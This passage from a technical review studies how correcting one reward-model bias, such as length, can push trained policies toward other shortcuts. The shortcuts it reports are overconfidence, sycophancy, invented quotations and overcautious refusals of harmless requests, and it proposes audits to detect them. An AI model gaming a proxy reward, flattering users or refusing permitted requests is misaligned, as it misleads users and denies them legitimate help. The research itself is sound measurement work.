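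The figures support only part of this explanation. The gap between stated confidence and trivia accuracy grew by 19 points, from 24 to 43, but 15 of those points came from lower accuracy and only 4 from higher confidence. Nobody tested whether the reward model scored this policy's more confident answers higher. The experiment is good evidence that a length penalty can make a policy worse in ways other than length, but weaker evidence that the pressure shifted to confidence.

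The size of the harm is also uncertain. The 95 percent interval for trivia accuracy at the highest penalty runs from 29 to 52 percent, and the study covers one policy, one reward model and one set of training prompts. Miao and colleagues reported a related problem in larger models in 2025. They trained three policies with the same form of penalty, and quality still declined late in training. The remaining problem was overcautious refusals, which they showed with examples but did not measure against a policy trained without the penalty.

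### Why a fixed test set cannot settle the question

A fixed test set, or audit distribution, doesn't show which features occur together in a particular policy's answers.

Suppose a scorer gives one point for each unit of quality, length or confidence, and a correction removes exactly the points for length. In a test set where the three features are unrelated, the corrected scores no longer vary with length and still rise with quality and confidence as much as before, so the correction would pass any test on this set.

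Now train a policy against the scorer, with the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy. The best policy under this penalty is

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

where $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the starting policy, $r$ is the proxy score and $\beta$ is the strength of the penalty. If the features follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1, training shifts the average of feature $j$ by

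$$\text{shift}_j = \frac{1}{\beta}\sum_k \rho_{jk}\,a_k$$

where $a_k$ is the number of points per unit of feature $k$ and $\rho_{jk}$ is the correlation between the two features in the starting policy's answers. Rewarding one feature also moves every feature that goes with it.

Let $\beta = 1$, and suppose that this policy's longer answers tend to be less confident (a correlation of −0.5) and slightly better (+0.25), while confidence and quality are unrelated. With the original scorer, training raises confidence by $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$ and quality by $1 + 0.25 = 1.25$. With the corrected scorer, it raises both by 1. Rewarding length reduced the gain in confidence and increased the gain in quality, so training without that reward produces more confident and less accurate answers than training with the original scorer.

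The same correction has other effects on other policies. The last two columns compare training with the corrected scorer to training with the original.

| Correlation of length with confidence | Correlation of length with quality | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.5 | The correction succeeds |
| −0.5 | −0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | Quality improves, but confidence rises too |
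| −0.5 | +0.25 | +0.5 | −0.25 | Another shortcut grows and quality falls |
| 0 | +0.5 | 0 | −0.5 | The correction removes something useful |

The scorer, the correction and the test set are identical in all four rows, so any statistic computed from the test set is also identical, even one that uses the true quality of every test answer. Lamparth and colleagues prove their theorem with an example of this kind. Adding more test questions or more kinds of bias to the benchmark doesn't help, because the missing information is about the policy.

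In their proof, length and confidence rise together, so confidence falls after the correction. They still call the third case substitution because their definition counts any change in an untargeted shortcut, in either direction. This makes the test for a clean success stricter than the ordinary meaning of "substitution" would, since a policy that became less overconfident as a side effect would also fail.

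The theorem also assumes that the test answers do not come from the policy. If they are sampled from the starting policy and $\beta$ is known, an auditor can estimate what training would do by weighting each answer by $e^{r/\beta}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting policy rarely produces, and many of the worst shortcuts appear in such answers.

Test scores can still be useful despite the theorem. Lamparth and colleagues cite experiments by Wen and colleagues with ten reward models of varying quality, in which accuracy on RewardBench had a correlation of 0.75 with results under best-of-N and 0.61 with those after reinforcement learning. A benchmark can help researchers choose between scorers even if it doesn't prove that a correction to one of them has worked.

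Accuracy on pairs also doesn't measure the scale of the scores. Halving every score changes no ranking, but under the formula above it has the same effect as doubling $\beta$, so the policy moves less. In the example, removing the points for length reduces the standard deviation of the test scores from 1.73 to 1.41. Part of the change after a correction can therefore come from weaker optimisation. Best-of-N uses only ranks, so it doesn't have this problem.

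### Measurements that can tell the outcomes apart

The remedy is to optimise against the original and corrected scorers in the same way, then compare the two sets of outputs on true quality and on each shortcut that the correction didn't target.

| | Other shortcuts stay the same | Another shortcut changes |
|---|---|---|
| Quality rises | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Quality stays the same | No practical effect | Neutral substitution |
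| Quality falls | Overcorrection | Harmful substitution |

Lamparth and colleagues prove that these measurements are sufficient, but this follows almost directly from the definitions, which use the same two changes. The changes are difficult to measure in practice. The researchers recommend using best-of-N or a short training run with at least two starting policies from different model families, and recording the length, confidence and sycophancy of the outputs. The measure of quality should be independent of the reward's criteria, since a judge with the same preferences would approve of the same flaws. They also recommend reporting the standard deviation of the scores before and after the correction.

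If quality falls, a developer can repeat the test with the correction at a quarter, half and three quarters of its strength. If any of these does better than no correction, the full correction was too strong. If none does, the cue probably carried useful information. In the third row of the example with four policies, quality falls in proportion to the strength of the correction, so no partial correction helps.

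These tests can rule out a shift only if it is to a feature on the developer's list. An independent audit of the reward model in the training experiment tested 17 suspected preferences and found ten that the model rewarded but a language-model judge rated unfavourably. The ten included invented quotations from named officials and triple spaces between words, which few developers would think to track.

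### How strong is the case for substitution?

Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models or preference training. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, sometimes in the reviewers' own tests. Twelve others reported better outputs but did not track a stated list of other shortcuts. The remaining 13 did not isolate the correction's effect on a policy's output quality. None of the 30 had the evidence needed to show that a correction improved outputs without making other shortcuts worse.

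This finding mainly shows that measurements are missing, so it is a weak basis for estimating how often one shortcut replaces another. A correction that improves outputs but also changes an untracked feature may still be well worth using. The five works with a decline include the activation method because of its result with the Ai2 model, although it improved selection with the other four models.

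Some of the twelve also measured side effects without specifically testing for substitution. A later version of Crome, for example, raised the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval from 52.4 to 59.9 percent, with slightly shorter answers on average. It had a small side effect in best-of-N, where the chosen answers refused harmless requests 0.1 to 0.7 percentage points more often than with the ordinary reward model.

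The conditions for one shortcut to replace another seem common. In 14,375 answers by eight language models to people who had described their own bad behaviour, the answers that endorsed the behaviour were 125 characters shorter on average, after controlling for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favour sycophancy. But in the training experiment, the penalty had no significant effect on how often the policy gave in to an objecting user. The policy already gave up most of its correct answers when users objected, which may have left little room for an increase. Giving in to an objection is also a different behaviour from endorsing someone's conduct. A correlation between two shortcuts is a good reason to measure both after a correction, but it doesn't establish that suppressing one will strengthen the other.
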